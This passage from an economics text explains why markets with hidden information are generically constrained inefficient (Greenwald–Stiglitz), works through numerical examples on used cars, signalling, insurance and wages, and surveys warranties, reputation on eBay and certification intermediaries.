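- The bakeries' owners need $40 to replace lost profit.
- The tax raises $100, exactly enough to pay both.

It would make no difference if bakeries bore more of the tax and buyers less, because the total would still be $100.

People will buy less bread. If sales fall by ten loaves, the town loses about 50 cents a day, because buyers valued those loaves at slightly more than they cost to bake. With a tax of one cent, sales fall by one loaf and the loss is about half a cent. A tax one-tenth the size causes one-hundredth of the loss. This is an instance of the envelope theorem. When people have already made the best choice available, a small change to that choice leaves them almost no worse off.

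A change in *z* is different, because its effect shrinks only in proportion to the tax. For a small enough tax, it is the only effect that matters:

*dR/dt* = Π − *B*

Here Π = Σ(∂*πᶠ*/∂*z*)(*dz/dt*) is the total change in firms' profits caused by the change in *z*, and *B* = Σ(∂*Eʰ*/∂*z*)(*dz/dt*) is the resulting change in what households would have to spend to stay as well off as before. If *z* is average quality and the tax raises it, firms that buy the good make more profit and households can be as well off for less money. Π is then positive, *B* is negative, and the government has money left over.

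Like the first welfare theorem, the argument assumes that people and firms act in their own interest. They have already chosen what is best for them in everything they control, so a small tax does them little harm. But nobody chooses *z*, and competition gives nobody a reason to move it to its best level.

### Why the remaining effect is rarely zero

The original outcome can be constrained efficient only if Π − *B* is zero. If the difference is positive, a small tax on the good helps, and if it is negative, a small subsidy does. The same condition applies to every good the government could tax, so with a thousand such goods, a thousand differences must all be exactly zero.

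The net effect on firms and households is zero in the textbook economy, which has no *z*, and in an economy where no tax can affect *z*. In any other economy, it is zero only if the effects on firms and households cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence.

Economists call a property generic if it holds for almost every economy, meaning that someone who drew people's tastes and possessions at random would practically never find an exception. An exception requires a coincidence, like two strangers being exactly the same height, and a slight change would undo it. Greenwald and Stiglitz argue informally that efficiency under imperfect information is such an exception. They assume that an equilibrium exists and that demand and supply respond smoothly to prices. Their result concerns how often an improvement exists, so the improvement can still be tiny.

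### A subsidy that brings out better cars

In a market where only average quality is hidden, the formula implies that any small tax or subsidy that raises the average quality of what is for sale is beneficial. The government can ignore what owners give up by selling better cars, because the owners whom a small subsidy persuades to sell would be almost as happy to keep their cars.

In one of the variants of Akerlof's market described earlier, 100 cars are worth between $2,500 and $12,500 to their owners, with values spread evenly. Each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer, and buyers outnumber cars. The price is $7,500, and only the worse half of the cars sell.

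Now suppose the government pays sellers $25 for every car sold. Better cars come onto the market, so buyers are willing to pay more, and that brings out still better cars. The market settles when buyers pay $7,575 and sellers receive $7,600. About one more car sells, and the average car for sale is worth $75 more to a buyer.

| | No subsidy | $25 subsidy | $1,250 subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay | $7,500 | $7,575 | $11,250 |
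| Sellers receive | $7,500 | $7,600 | $12,500 |
| Cars sold | 50 | 51 | 100 |
| Total gains from trade | $125,000 | about $128,750 | $375,000 |

Each of the original 50 sellers receives an extra $100. If the government takes that back, it collects $5,000. After paying $1,275 for the subsidy, it has about $3,700 left, and nobody is worse off. The formula gives almost the same figure, since an improvement of $75 for each of 50 buyers is worth $3,750. Society gains the same amount when a car worth about $7,500 to its owner goes to a buyer who values it at $11,250.

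The owner of that extra car gets almost none of this because, as Akerlof pointed out, most of the reward for quality goes to other sellers. In a market ten times as large, one more good car would raise the average by only a tenth as much, but for ten times as many buyers. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that such effects therefore persist in large economies, even though each person's influence on the market shrinks.

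A subsidy of $1,250 per car brings every car onto the market and triples the gains from trade. For 100 cars it costs $125,000, half of the $250,000 increase in gains. If the government pays for it by charging all 100 owners $1,250 each, an owner who sells keeps $11,250. Most owners are better off than before, but the eighth with the best cars, which are worth more than $11,250 to them, lose up to $1,250 each.

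In the theorem, the government can set a different payment for each household, which avoids these losses. If it charged $2,500 to each owner of a car from the worse half and nothing to the others, it would raise the same $125,000. Owners of the worse cars would keep $10,000 instead of $7,500, and no one else would lose. But the government would have to know which owners have the worse cars, which is the information that buyers lack.

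The right policy may also be a tax. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's example of a labor market where employers cannot judge individual workers, a wage subsidy raises average ability if able workers respond to pay more than others do, and lowers it if they respond less. Under advantageous selection in insurance, the last people to buy are worse risks than the average customer, so a small tax on policies would improve the pool by deterring them.

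Greenwald and Stiglitz suggest that the government could test a random sample of workers or cars to find out whether its policy was working, because the rule depends only on the average.

### Taxing the signal

When workers can signal their ability, employers hire from two pools with different average quality. Suppose workers with a certificate produce $50,000 a year on average, workers without one produce $40,000, and employers pay each worker their group's average. A borderline worker produces $45,000. Getting the certificate costs this worker the equivalent of $10,000 a year in fees and effort, so the $10,000 raise only just makes it worthwhile.

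A small tax on certificates leads the borderline worker to go without one. The worker is no worse off, losing $10,000 in pay but saving $10,000 in costs. Employers get the same $45,000 of work for $40,000 instead of $50,000. This $10,000 gain goes to employers, or to workers if competition raises wages. Average output also rises in both pools, because the worker was below average among certified workers and is above average among uncertified ones.

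This example assumes that the certificate does not help employers put people in the right jobs. If quality matters more in the jobs that go to certificate holders, a tax still helps when it discourages the weakest of them from getting the certificate, but it may do harm if it discourages the strongest.

Spence's example gives the same answer in a different way. The least schooling that separates the two groups is 1 unit, which costs an able worker 0.5. Suppose the government taxes schooling at 0.25 per unit. Each unit now costs a less able worker 1.25, so requiring 0.8 units is enough to keep less able workers out. Each able worker spends 0.4 on schooling and 0.2 on tax.

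If half of the workers are able, the tax raises 0.1 per worker, and the government can give each worker 0.1. Able workers keep 2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5, the same as before, and less able workers get 1.1 instead of 1. If more than half are able, both groups gain. The government does not need to know who is able. The tax works because a payment deters imitators just as effectively as wasted effort does, and the government can give the payment back. This result depends on the market settling at the lowest requirement that separates the groups.

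Earlier work on screening suggested that a government could not do this well. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance market, low-risk customers get the best policy that high-risk customers will not want to buy. A government that cannot tell the two groups apart faces the same limit, so it seems unable to help one group without hurting the other. Greenwald and Stiglitz object that this reasoning covers only one market and treats all other prices as fixed. The limit may change if those prices do.

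They illustrate this with pencils. Suppose able students do calculations in their heads and so use fewer pencils than other students. A tax on pencils then makes schooling more expensive mainly for less able students, so able students need less schooling to stand out. AI tools had the opposite effect on cover letters, because they made good letters easier to write mainly for the weakest writers. A pencil tax distorts the pencil market slightly, but it reduces a much larger waste in education.

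### Fire extinguishers and alcohol

In insurance with moral hazard, *z* is the average care that customers take. Premiums depend on this average because the insurer cannot see how careful any one customer is. When one customer takes more care, nearly all of the saving in claims goes to the others through lower premiums.

Suppose a fire extinguisher costs $50 and saves the insurer $30 in expected claims. A household that buys one only because of a $1 subsidy values it at between $49 and $50, so the purchase wastes at most $1 and saves the insurer $30. The same reasoning supports the alcohol tax described earlier. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model, the benefit of a small tax or subsidy equals the fall in expected insurance payments, which a government could measure. Compensation is simpler here than in the used-car market because the model assumes all households are identical.

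The result depends on what insurers can observe. If an insurer could see everything a household bought, it could offer its own discount for a fire extinguisher, and taxes and subsidies on goods would achieve nothing more. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that the practical question is whether insurers can monitor what each household buys or whether a government can more easily tax sales.

It also depends on the number of goods. Arnott and Stiglitz (1986), in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, trace the belief that such insurance markets are constrained efficient to studies that all assume a single consumer good, a linear production technology, and insurers who can see how much insurance each customer buys in total. The belief is correct under those assumptions but fails if any of them is dropped. With only one good, for example, there is no extinguisher to subsidize. Arnott, Greenwald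 and Stiglitz, in *Information and Economic Efficiency*, likewise attribute the wider dispute about constrained efficiency to differences in assumptions.

### Wages and job searches

The 1986 proof assumes that supply equals demand, which rules out unemployment. But employers may pay more than they need to fill their vacancies, because better-paid workers produce more. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage. Some people who want to work at that wage then cannot find a job. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1988) extend their method to this case in *Pareto Inefficiency of Market Economies*.

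An employer hires until one more worker would add nothing to profit. But that job might be worth $8,000 a year to an unemployed person. The employer has no reason to count this benefit, so employers hire too few people. Wages are also likely to be too low, even though they are above the level at which everyone could find work. A small raise would benefit every worker and hardly affect the profit of an employer who had already chosen the most profitable wage. In the simplest version of the model, a small wage subsidy increases employment and recovers part of the loss.

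Searching for jobs and workers has side effects too. A person who looks harder for a job makes others less likely to find one. A company that recruits more actively helps job seekers but makes it harder for other companies to fill their vacancies. Greenwald and Stiglitz suspect that the benefit to job seekers is usually larger than the harm to other companies, so that companies recruit too little, but they have not proved it.

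### Economies with missing insurance markets

Sometimes people cannot insure against a risk even though no one knows more than anyone else. The variable *z* then consists of the prices in each possible future. Lee and Zeckhauser's producers, who all ignored how their output would affect prices, were an example. Magill and Quinzii give another, about saving, in their introduction to the collection *Incomplete Markets*.

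In their example, people save this year and work next year, when firms will use the savings as capital. Suppose half will be able to do 1.5 units of work and the rest only 0.5, but nobody knows yet who will be in which half, and no one sells insurance against a bad year. If everyone saved slightly less, firms would have less capital. Wages would fall because each worker would be less productive, and the return on savings would rise because capital would be scarcer.

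These two changes cancel on average. If the wage falls by $10 per unit of work, each person's savings earn $10 more. People who have a good year lose $15 in wages and gain $10 on their savings, so they are $5 worse off. People who have a bad year lose only $5 in wages, so they are $5 better off. The price changes therefore provide a little of the insurance that nobody sells. Saving less also moves some spending from next year to this year, but that matters very little because people had already chosen the balance between the two years that they liked best.

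Everyone would want this insurance in advance, but no one can create it alone, because one person's savings do not affect the wage. According to Magill and Quinzii, the government could provide it by taxing the return to capital and sharing the revenue equally.

Economists had been finding inefficiencies of this kind since the 1970s. Peter Diamond had shown in 1967 that a stock market can be constrained efficient in an economy with one good. In 1975, Oliver Hart showed that it may not be with several goods, and he found a case in which opening one more financial market makes everyone worse off. Magill and Quinzii write that such findings shocked economic theorists, who had assumed that more markets lead to better outcomes.

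Newbery and Stiglitz (1984) show in *Pareto Inferior Trade* that free trade between two risky economies without insurance markets can leave everyone worse off than no trade. In a closed economy, prices can partly insure farmers against a failed harvest, because farmers get a higher price for what is left. If trade lets buyers turn to another country's harvest, the price rises less and farmers lose that protection.

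Stiglitz (1982), in *The Inefficiency of the Stock Market Equilibrium*, showed that when there is more than one good, the stock market is constrained efficient only in special cases. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending among goods in the same proportions whatever their income. Even then, the market is constrained efficient for every technology only if one of two further conditions holds. Either price changes always exactly offset changes in output, so investors face no real risk, or everyone dislikes risk to the same degree, so no one trades shares. In both cases, people would have no use for the missing insurance markets.

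John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis gave a separate and more rigorous proof in 1986, the same year as Greenwald and Stiglitz. They studied economies where people trade goods and a limited set of financial assets. Their planner can change only the assets that people hold, and must then let them trade goods at market prices. They proved that, under certain conditions, the planner can make everyone better off in a generic economy of this kind.

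The proof works by changing who has money in each possible future. If people differ in how they spend an extra dollar, this changes the prices of goods, which helps people who sell what has become more expensive and hurts people who buy it. With complete insurance markets, everyone would place the same relative value on a dollar in each future, and the gains and losses would cancel. Without complete insurance markets, a dollar after a bad harvest may be worth far more to a farmer than to a shopkeeper, so the right price changes can leave both better off.

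*Generic Inefficiency of Stock Market Equilibrium When Markets Are Incomplete* (Geanakoplos, Magill and colleagues, 1990) extended the result to economies in which firms decide how much to invest. Changes in production affect prices directly, so the result no longer requires people to differ in how they spend an extra dollar. Investment is inefficient for almost any distribution of initial possessions if there are at least two goods and too few financial assets to cover every risk.

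Neither proof was a proposal for governments to choose people's investments, which Magill and Quinzii note would require so much detailed information that the cost would be prohibitive. Later researchers have therefore looked for simpler tools, such as taxes and subsidies on buying particular securities. Even these can be guaranteed to help everyone in a general economy only if there are more kinds of securities than people, because each person's wellbeing is a separate target and each tax is one instrument.

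## What the Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem does and does not show

Prescott and Townsend (1984), in *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, showed that insurance markets with moral hazard can be constrained efficient. Two years later, Greenwald and Stiglitz found that some tax or subsidy can almost always improve on such markets. Both results are correct despite their apparent conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about what insurers can see.

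### When competition copes with moral hazard

In the earlier insurance example, people had $100 and might lose $64 of it. Suppose they are all alike, and each can cut the chance of a loss from 50 to 25 percent by taking care, which is a slight nuisance. Someone with full cover has no reason to take care, so full cover costs an insurer $32 on average. Someone with $44 of cover still has $20 at stake and takes care, so that policy costs only $11 on average. Insurers cannot see how careful a customer is, but they can infer it from the policy the customer holds. If competition drives each premium down to cost, people who buy full cover pay a premium that includes the cost of the extra losses from not taking care.

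This works only if customers cannot secretly buy more insurance elsewhere. Someone who bought the other $20 of cover from a second insurer for $5 would have full cover for $16. They would stop taking care and cost the two insurers $32. Prescott and Townsend rule this out in their model, where each household buys a single contract that settles what it will consume in every event. Everyone honors these contracts, and nobody trades again afterwards, even if some people would then gain from it.

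They reach the same result for a labor market in which employers cannot tell how much a worker minds working at a given time. The best contract may then be a lottery, in which some people who ask for less work get none and others have to work very long hours. Workers who could easily manage normal hours dread very long ones, so the lottery discourages them from asking for less work. A planner with the same information as employers could do no better, so the resulting unemployment does not by itself show that the market has failed.

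Greenwald and Stiglitz accept that if a contract specifies everything a household consumes, a tax on alcohol or a subsidy for fire extinguishers cannot improve the outcome. In 1993, Arnott and colleagues asked what a government can do that the market cannot. One answer is that a government can tax alcohol sales without monitoring each customer.

Bisin, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2010), in *Markets and contracts*, also trace the difference to whether others can observe a person's trades. They study large anonymous markets, where nobody can observe anyone else's trades. In one example, a contract promises corn of either of two qualities. Sellers choose which to deliver, and every buyer gets the average. For adverse selection, they prove that almost every economy of this kind is constrained inefficient. The government can make everyone better off by taxing contracts and paying everyone the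 same amount. The proof requires that people differ enough from one another and that there are more kinds of contract than people.

### Markets for the missing rights

Prescott and Townsend could not extend their result to adverse selection. When all customers are alike when they sign, each policy has a single cost, and its price can equal that cost. But if some customers already know they are high risks, the same $44 of cover costs the insurer $22 for a high-risk buyer and $11 for a low-risk one, so a single price cannot equal both costs. The difficulty would disappear if people could sign contracts before learning their own risk.

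Bisin and Gottardi (2006), in *Efficient Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection*, treat the problem as an externality between customers. When low-risk customers get more cover, their policy becomes more attractive to high-risk customers, who then need better terms to stay with their own policy. If nobody has to pay for this effect, competition leads to the separating menu that Rothschild and Stiglitz described. In the earlier example, that menu is constrained inefficient when fewer than about 23 percent of customers are high-risk, because both groups would then gain if low-risk customers subsidized high-risk ones.

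Bisin and Gottardi propose putting a price on the effect, as some governments do with pollution permits. Insurers who serve low-risk people would have to buy high-risk people's rights to trade in that market. The payments might resemble the subsidy in Miyazaki's contracts, to which each low-risk person paid 99 cents. Competition is then constrained efficient, but a regulator has to stop people from buying the low-risk policy without the necessary rights.

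*A Market-Based Solution for Fire Sales and Other Pecuniary Externalities* (Kilenthong and Townsend, 2021) applies the idea to externalities that work through prices. In its example, half the people are well off this year and the other half next year, but nobody can lend. The first group therefore stores goods and sells some next year.

In Kilenthong and Townsend's model, people choose in advance the price at which they will trade next year. Each possible price has its own exchange, where people pay or receive a fee that depends on how much they plan to trade. Everyone chooses a price of 0.597 for the stored good, compared with 0.557 in a market without these exchanges, and the first group stores 13 percent less. The second group receives a fee this year, when it is poor, for agreeing to pay the higher price next year, when it is well off, so the arrangement partly replaces the missing loan.

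The results so far depend on what others can observe and on what has a price:

| Setting | Can others observe a person's trades? | What has a price | Is competition constrained efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard (Prescott and Townsend) | Yes | Whole contracts | Yes |
| Adverse selection without rights (Bisin and Gottardi) | Yes | Contracts for each risk group | Only sometimes |
| Adverse selection with rights (Bisin and Gottardi) | Yes | Contracts and rights to trade | Yes |
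| Adverse selection in anonymous markets (Bisin and colleagues) | No | Contracts open to anyone | Almost never |

### How a government could compensate the losers

In Kilenthong and Townsend's example, the market for rights leaves the first group worse off. Its loss is equivalent to consuming 1.8 percent less of everything, while the second group's gain is equivalent to consuming 7.6 percent more. Kilenthong and Townsend note that the first group would need a separate payment to come out ahead.

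With Greenwald and Stiglitz's taxes, as with the large used-car subsidy, the government can set the right payment for each household only if it knows who gains and who loses.

Greenwald and Stiglitz show that taxes can sometimes take the place of these payments. If the government knows what each class of consumer is like, but not who belongs to which class, it can generally make everyone better off when there are more taxable goods than classes. For example, if students, parents and pensioners all lose from a tax on alcohol, the government could subsidize textbooks, children's shoes and heating until each class was as well off as before. It could then share out any money left over.

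This requires the classes to buy different things. If owners of good and bad cars differ only in the cars they own, no subsidy for shoes or heating can favor one group over the other. If every household is different enough to count as its own class, there will not be enough goods to tax. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge that a government needs much more information to compensate people through taxes on goods than through direct payments. They call what a government can know a central question, but set it aside for the rest of the paper.

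It is easier to find out whether a policy creates a gain at all. If hidden quality is the market's only problem, testing a random sample of cars or workers can show this, but not who would need a share of the gain. As Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge, the test is less simple when an economy has several such problems at once, but they expect one effect to dominate in some cases. To judge an alcohol tax, for instance, a government may need to know little more than how the tax changes the accident rate.

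### Real markets and real governments

In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized comparing real markets with ideal governments, which he called the "nirvana" approach. He thought economists should compare institutions that could exist. Constrained efficiency partly meets this standard, because the planner has no more information than the traders. Greenwald and Stiglitz rejected a title for their paper that called such economies "imperfect", because they considered information costs as real as production costs.

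But their planner wants only to make people better off and faces no voters or lobbyists. Greenwald and Stiglitz say in a footnote that they ignore the political process, and that critics may therefore claim they have not shown that an improvement is possible in practice. That criticism seems fair, because a government that is free to tax any good because of its side effects can also do so to please an industry, and we can't tell from the theorem how often it would.

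A well-meaning government can do worse than a market when insurance can change after people have acted. In *Competitive Markets without Commitment*, Netzer and Scheuer (2010) study people who decide how much effort to put into avoiding a loss before their insurance is final. Once they have made that effort, a benevolent government has no reason to leave anyone exposed to risk. People expect this and make less effort. Firms may also want to change their contracts at that point, but they cannot tell who made an effort. Adverse selection then stops them from offering everyone the same generous cover, so in this model people have more reason to make an effort under the market than under the government.

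Stiglitz (2017), in *The Revolution of Information Economics*, wrote that the economics of information had upset the longstanding presumption that markets are efficient, with profound implications for policy. The theorem does undermine that presumption, but it does not create a presumption in favor of any particular government action. Arnott and Stiglitz similarly point out that carelessness among insured people does not prove that a market is constrained inefficient. To prove that, someone has to identify an intervention that would do better.

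### Inefficient or harmful

The theorem also leaves open how much an intervention could achieve. In the earlier bread example, a tax of *t* dollars a loaf costs the town 50*t*² dollars a day, because people buy less bread. Suppose the tax also has a useful side effect, worth *g* dollars a day for each dollar of tax. The town's net gain is then

*gt* − 50*t*²

Greenwald and Stiglitz advise raising a tax until the harm from a further increase equals the benefit. Here the best tax is *g*/100, and the gain is *g*²/200. If *g* is $10, the best tax is ten cents and the town gains 50 cents a day. If *g* is $1, the best tax is one cent and the gain is half a cent. So when the side effect is a tenth as strong, the gain is a hundredth as large. The untaxed market is inefficient under the theorem in both cases, even though the gains are small compared with the roughly $3,000 a day the town spends on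 bread.

The gain can be large, as with the used-car subsidy that tripled the gains from trade, but it is small in Kilenthong and Townsend's example. They weight the two groups' welfare so that a small transfer of income between the groups would leave the weighted total unchanged. On those weights, the market for rights is worth about as much as 0.4 percent more consumption for everyone, whereas a working loan market would be worth about 16 percent. In insurance markets, economists have mostly measured losses of a few percent or less, though markets that have disappeared are hard to include. Greenwald and Stiglitz suspect that many small inefficiencies, in queues, job searches and elsewhere, add up to a large one, but they do not estimate the total.

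A market can also be far from efficient and still do a lot of good. Without the subsidy, the used-car market achieves only a third of its possible gains, yet nobody would be better off if it closed. In Spence's job market, by contrast, signaling can leave every worker worse off than they would be without it when nearly all of them have high ability. Free trade can also make everyone worse off in Newbery and Stiglitz's economies without insurance.

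All three outcomes are constrained inefficient. Whether they are harmful depends instead on how they compare with having no market, no signaling or no trade. To be benign, an optimizing process must produce results that are good for people, but not necessarily the best attainable. The used-car market meets that standard, but a job market doesn't if nearly all workers are able and still have to signal.

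## Warranties, reputation, certification and disclosure: how hidden quality is repaired

The subsidies and minimum prices described so far all need a government. Traders can often act more directly, by showing the quality before the sale or making the seller pay for bad quality afterwards. Akerlof named guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and professional licenses as institutions that help. He also thought hidden quality explained what merchants do. Someone who can tell good cars from bad and guarantee them to buyers may earn as much as the full difference between a car's value to its owner and its value to the buyer.

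### Warranties

Suppose a good used car has a 10 percent chance of breaking down in its first year with a new owner, a bad one has a 50 percent chance, and a repair costs $1,000. A one-year warranty covering the repair then costs the seller of a good car $100 on average and the seller of a bad car $500. If buyers pay $300 more for a car with this warranty, the seller of a good car gains $200 on average by offering it, while the seller of a bad car would lose $200. At any premium between $100 and $500, only sellers of good cars gain by offering the warranty, so buyers can use it to tell good cars from bad ones.

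A warranty is a signal, but it wastes much less than schooling does in Spence's example, because what the seller pays for a repair is money the buyer saves. Shifting the risk to the seller may even be a gain, because a dealer with hundreds of cars can bear it more easily than a family with one.

The more extra buyers will pay for a good car, the longer the warranty has to be to deter sellers of bad ones. If good cars also last longer, buyers might pay $800 more for a car with a one-year warranty. Sellers of bad cars would then offer one too, since they would spend $500 to gain $800. A two-year warranty would stop them. Buyers would pay about $900 more for a car with one, because the second year of cover on a good car is worth another $100 to them. But if breakdowns are as likely in the second year as in the first, the warranty would cost sellers of bad cars $1,000. Sellers of good cars would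 still offer it, because it would cost them only $200.

Careless buyers make warranties more expensive. If owners who never pay for repairs also stop changing the oil, the chance that a good car breaks down might rise from 10 to 30 percent, and the warranty would cost the seller $300 instead of $100. Sellers can respond as insurers do, by making the customer pay part of the bill. If the buyer pays $400 of each repair and so takes care again, the warranty costs the seller $60 for a good car and $300 for a bad one. A price premium between those two amounts would still lead only sellers of good cars to offer the warranty.

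A seller who cannot pay is a more serious problem. Suppose sellers of bad cars expect to be bankrupt or out of reach four times out of five when the bill arrives. The warranty then costs them only $100 on average, the same as it costs an honest dealer with a good car, so buyers can no longer use it to tell good cars from bad ones.

Even a solvent seller may refuse to pay out on a guarantee. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, point out that specifying a guarantee and taking a seller to court over it can be expensive. Some qualities, such as the taste of a hamburger, are hard for a judge to measure. Klein and Leffler suggest that the threat of losing future customers may be the cheapest way of "guaranteeing the guarantee".

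### The price of a good reputation

Klein and Leffler examine how far that threat can go by itself by assuming that no court enforces any promise about quality. They otherwise favor honesty by assuming that customers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all, and that the firm cannot start again under another name. Even then, firms always cheat at the ordinary competitive price.

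Suppose good paint costs $20 a can to make, and poor paint costs $10 and looks the same in the can but starts to peel within a year. If competition has pushed the price of good paint down to $20, an honest firm only covers its costs, so it has no future profits to lose by cheating. It could make $10 a can by selling poor paint at that price for a year and then closing. Buyers who understand this will pay only $10 for any paint, so no firm will make good paint.

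At $21, an honest firm earns $1 a can. If it cheated, it would make an extra $10 a can this year but lose $1 a can in every later year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $1 a year forever is worth $10, so $21 is just enough to keep the firm honest. In general, honesty pays if

*m*/*r* ≥ *s*,

where *m* is the profit on each honest sale, *s* is what the firm saves by cheating, and *r* is the interest rate over the time it takes customers to find out.

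A firm that cheats would also want to sell more, because poor paint is cheap to make. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough price can still keep the firm honest under very general conditions. At an interest rate of 5 percent, raising the price would fail to do this only if the firm increased its output more than twentyfold when it cheated.

The delay before customers find out matters a great deal. With the same costs and 10 percent interest a year, these prices would be needed:

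| Time until poor paint shows | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $21.00 |
| 3 years | $23.31 |
| 5 years | $26.11 |
| 10 years | $35.94 |

Even a high price gives sellers no reason to maintain quality if buyers never discover the faults. Reputation therefore protects buyers of experience goods, such as wine, much better than buyers of credence goods. In a survey of research on reputation-based arrangements, MacLeod finds that how well they work depends heavily on the good, and that better law can often raise output.

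A rival cannot win customers by offering good paint for $20.50, because buyers would see that it has too little to lose. Firms instead compete by spending on things like advertising or an expensive shop. Klein and Leffler argue that this spending can reassure buyers even if the advertisements contain no information. The firm recovers the money only if it stays in business, so buyers can see that it has something to lose. Adam Smith similarly thought that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

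Reputation therefore still leaves some inefficiency. A household that values good paint at $20.50 goes without it, although the paint would cost only $20 to make. But this loss is small compared with the loss if no good paint were sold at all.

A brand can also create repeat customers where there would otherwise be few. Akerlof noticed that American chain restaurants are most common along highways between cities. Their customers are seldom local and may never return to the same branch, but they may stop at another. Local people know which restaurants are good, so they have less use for the brand.

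### What a good name is worth on eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay usually pay a stranger before they see the goods. The site lets buyers and sellers rate each other after each sale and shows bidders the seller's score. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, tested how much a good score is worth. Earlier studies had compared different sellers, but sellers with high scores may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster.

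One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in old postcards, with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He paired similar lots and chose at random which lot in each pair to list under his own name and which to list under one of seven new identities, which buyers did not know were his. Across 198 pairs, 63 percent of the lots listed under his own name sold, compared with 56 percent of those listed under the new identities. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more to the established name, although the data are consistent with anything from no premium to about 18 percent.

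On eBay, unlike in Klein and Leffler's model, a seller with a bad record can register again under a new name. The seller then loses the 8 percent premium for an established reputation until the new name earns one. If that takes a year, the loss is 8 percent of a year's sales, or about four weeks' worth. This would deter a seller whom buyers would expose within a week or two, but not one who could collect two months of payments before anyone complained.

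Resnick and colleagues also bought some of Swanson's lots so they could give three of his new identities one or two negative ratings. In 35 further pairs, these ratings did not affect what buyers would pay. That surprised them, because earlier eBay data suggested that a bad rating helped predict later ones. Among sellers with short records, 2.5 percent of sales drew a neutral or negative rating if the seller already had one, compared with 0.7 percent if the seller had none.

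Buyers may not have seen the negative ratings, because eBay then displayed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and bidders had to click to see more. The extra risk was also small. Even if every problem cost the buyer the full price, an increase of 1.8 percentage points would cost buyers an average of only 27 cents on a $15 lot. And with so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

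Ratings also lose information when nearly all of them are good. Only about 1 percent of eBay sellers' ratings were negative. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, argue that this tends to get worse over time. People do not want to harm the person they are rating, so they give a good score. That raises the average, which makes an honest middling score more harmful.

Sellers can also buy ratings, which makes ratings a less reliable sign of quality, much as AI-written cover letters make job applications a less reliable sign of ability. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Average ratings rose briefly, and the manipulation increased sales. After the sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests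 that most of the products were poor.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Buyers can rely on an expert who inspects the goods instead of on other customers, but the expert also has interests. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a monopoly certifier can profit most by revealing only whether quality passes some minimal standard. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives a short version of the argument, in which the certifier inspects nothing.

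Suppose sellers have no use for their own goods, which are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, with values spread evenly. Without a certifier, buyers pay $50 for any of them. A certifier then offers a certificate for $50 to anyone who asks. If buyers believe that only a seller with worthless goods would go without one, they will pay nothing for uncertified goods. Every other seller buys the certificate, sells for $50 and keeps nothing. The certifier takes all the gains from trade, and buyers know hardly more than before.

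This depends on what buyers believe, because no seller would need a certificate if buyers ignored it. It also depends on there being only one certifier, since Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Other changes to the model also make a monopoly certifier reveal more. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, finds that it will rank sellers in several levels if buyers already have rough estimates of quality. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, let sellers choose how good to make their products. A certifier that revealed nothing would give sellers no reason to make good ones. They find that a monopoly certifier improves quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

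Celik and Strausz add that a certificate can reveal both what the seller already knows and what only a test would show. In their main example, sellers know the chance that their product is good but not whether it is. Information is useful because buyers want more of a good product than of a bad one. If a product known to be good creates gains of $100, the average gains are $25 without any information, $33 if buyers know what sellers know, and $50 if tests reveal everything.

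The certifier in this example stops at $33, even though tests would cost it nothing. It can reveal what sellers know by offering certificates at different prices. A seller with an 80 percent chance of having a good product pays $64, and one with a 50 percent chance pays $25. Buyers see the price and infer the chance that the product is good, and the certifier collects all the gains.

Testing would limit how much the certifier can collect from sellers. If it offered a test at a price that sellers with poor prospects could afford, sellers with better prospects would want the same deal, because they are more likely to pass. The certifier would have to leave these stronger sellers some profit to keep them from taking that deal. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should worry more about tests not being carried out than about what sellers are hiding. In other versions of the model, the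 certifier does some testing, but still too little.

### Fees and the precision of grades

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers often pay them. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators blamed inflated ratings partly on fees that rose with the rating. They proposed that borrowers pay a flat fee in advance, regardless of the rating. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier can respond to flat fees by making its grades less informative.

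Suppose half of the sellers have goods worth $100 to buyers and the other half have goods worth $40. If the certifier can charge different fees for different grades, it can grade everything accurately, charging $60 for the top grade and nothing for the lower one. Every seller then keeps $40, and the certifier earns an average of $30 per seller. If the fee has to be the same for everyone, sellers of the poorer goods will not pay for a grade that exposes them. The certifier can instead give all sellers the same certificate for $30. Certified goods then sell for $70, so the sellers and the certifier earn the same as before, but buyers can no longer tell the goods apart.

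In this model, the loss of information does no economic harm because the same trades take place. The loss would matter if buyers needed the grades for other decisions. Pollrich and Strausz also assume that certifiers grade honestly, so their result does not show whether flat fees would reduce the inflated ratings that worried regulators.

Less precise grades can leave buyers better informed because more sellers seek them. Few mediocre sellers will pay for an exact grade, but they may pay for one they share with somewhat better sellers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, give the example of Energy Star, a voluntary American label that shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use. A separate label with exact figures is compulsory for large appliances.

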